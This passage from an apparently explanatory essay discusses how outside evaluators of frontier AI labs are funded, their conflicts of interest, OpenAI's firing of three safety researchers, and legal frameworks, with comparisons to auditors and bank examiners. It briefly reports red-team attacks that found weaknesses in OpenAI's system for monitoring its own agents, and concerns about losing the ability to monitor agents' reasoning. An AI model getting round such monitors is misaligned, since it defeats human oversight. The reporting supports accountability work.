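Apollo Research takes the opposite position on payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in more established industries. Epoch AI is in between. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but according to *Support us*, it also receives funding from large AI companies such as Google.

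Philanthropic funding has drawbacks that strengthen the case for developers paying testers. Philanthropists can stop giving, and a field that relies on them may stay too small to test every important model. Donors can also influence which risks a tester studies. If developers do pay, it would be better for them to pay into a shared fund that assigns testers to companies, so that no single developer could punish a tester by ending its contract. CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources".

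Shared assumptions, as well as money, could bias a tester. According to Clubic, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, citing Anthropic's ties to the AI safety movement from which METR emerged. People with a shared background may well share assumptions about which dangers matter, which could make METR too alarmed about AI as easily as too lenient towards Anthropic. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's survey and of the reasoning in its risk reports is some evidence against leniency, but the two organisations could still share a blind spot.

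### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a more conventional conflict of interest. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought in 2026, will lead the work, which includes adversarial testing, checking safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is paying for this phase directly, and another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025.

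Accenture would therefore have a commercial reason to avoid a damaging finding even if its fee for the evaluation were fixed, because a report that Claude was unsafe could make Claude harder to sell to Accenture's clients. NPR found that the companies' announcements of the partnership didn't address this conflict.

In September, evaluators published an open letter that set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it by mid-October. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also argues that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to conflict with that condition.

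Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, and that independence and transparency are critical. Accenture could support that by disclosing how much it earns from its other work with Anthropic, and by keeping the staff who sell Claude away from decisions about Faculty's reports, budget and pay. These barriers would help, but Accenture's senior management would still benefit from both businesses. Excluding Accenture, however, would mean losing a large firm's staff and security, which small nonprofits lack. Anthropic could instead use Accenture for technical testing and leave the overall judgement about safety to an organisation without the commercial tie.

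### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on developers' employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had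 accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a very different account, saying that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* also quotes OpenAI's view that a public exchange wouldn't be productive.

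Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't described the breach and the researchers say they don't know what it was. Both could also be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still share something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against its critics than against others. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but their opinion is weak evidence about what happened.

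The dismissals could make employees more cautious whichever account is right. If staff don't know what led to them, they may tell a tester less than the rules allow. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outside organisations. This is a second-hand report from someone in dispute with OpenAI, though the fear is understandable.

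The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Some or all of that work may have predated the dismissals, but the agreement of 16 November came well after them.

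An agreement that permits staff interviews should specify which subjects employees may discuss, which documents they may hand over, and whom to ask when they are unsure. The developer could also agree not to punish employees for good-faith mistakes made while answering a tester's questions. Employees may still doubt that promise, so the tester should be able to hold some interviews without telling managers who took part.

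### Voluntary promises and legal duties

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to a general duty to use outside testers. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The Code makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if the company has made a serious effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception may matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

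In the United States, the promise that six companies made at the White House on 29 September is much weaker. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation but doesn't explain how the companies should conduct it. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company could satisfy the accord's wording with an evaluator that it selects and pays, and whose report it can edit.

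NPR reported that no law required outside evaluation, a claim worth checking against the current text of state laws such as Illinois's SB 315. In September, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws.

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed independent verification organisations in 2025. The government would license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce them nationally, and OpenAI has backed that part of the bill. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

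Licensing screens testers for competence and gives them something to lose if they do poor work. But if developers can still choose any licensed tester, those with the easiest tests may attract the most business. A regulator could counter this by assigning testers to developers itself, or by repeating a sample of each tester's tests and withdrawing the licence of any whose results were consistently too favourable.

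Evaluators have also begun to set their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which consists of "minimum operating conditions" and questions for testers to answer about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Such answers help readers interpret the results. For example, SecureBio disclosed that its test of OpenAI's Astra was shorter than agreed and that it had reduced the test's scope. Someone who saw only the results might have assumed that the missing tests had found nothing.

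AEF-1 makes poor conditions visible, though it can't force a developer to improve them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by researchers at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), sets out four levels of assurance. A report could combine AEF-1 with these levels, because readers can't learn from a level of assurance alone what conditions the auditor worked under.

### How far the comparison with auditors and bank examiners holds

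Financial auditing shows that outside scrutiny can work even when the company being examined pays for it, as listed companies usually do. Those companies must have an auditor, and auditors follow published accounting standards, answer to a regulator, and risk lawsuits if they are negligent.

These protections developed partly because auditors had failed. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001 and also earned large consulting fees from it. American law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, which is close to what the evaluators ask for in their letter. A comparable rule for AI would probably prevent Accenture from assessing Anthropic while helping to sell its products.

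AI evaluators lack some of the auditor's tools, however. An auditor can ask a company's bank or customers to confirm what the company's books show, but most of the evidence about how a developer trained and tested a model exists only inside the developer. Auditors also mainly check past transactions against settled rules, whereas AI evaluators have to predict what a model will do in new situations, and experts still disagree about how to test for this. A clean audit opinion therefore has a much more definite meaning than a favourable AI evaluation.

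Anthropic prefers to compare embedded evaluators with bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to detect dangerous practices early. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that it weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and long-established procedures. In his view, six people can't audit a frontier developer, and they may spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would judge the scheme by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

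The legal difference matters even more than the numbers. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't refuse to admit them or dismiss them. Some US agencies charge fees to the banks they examine, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank can't withhold them after a bad report. METR is at Anthropic by agreement. It has the advantage of being able to publish its findings, while examiners' findings about a particular bank are usually confidential. But a regulator can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only say publicly that Anthropic has ignored its findings.
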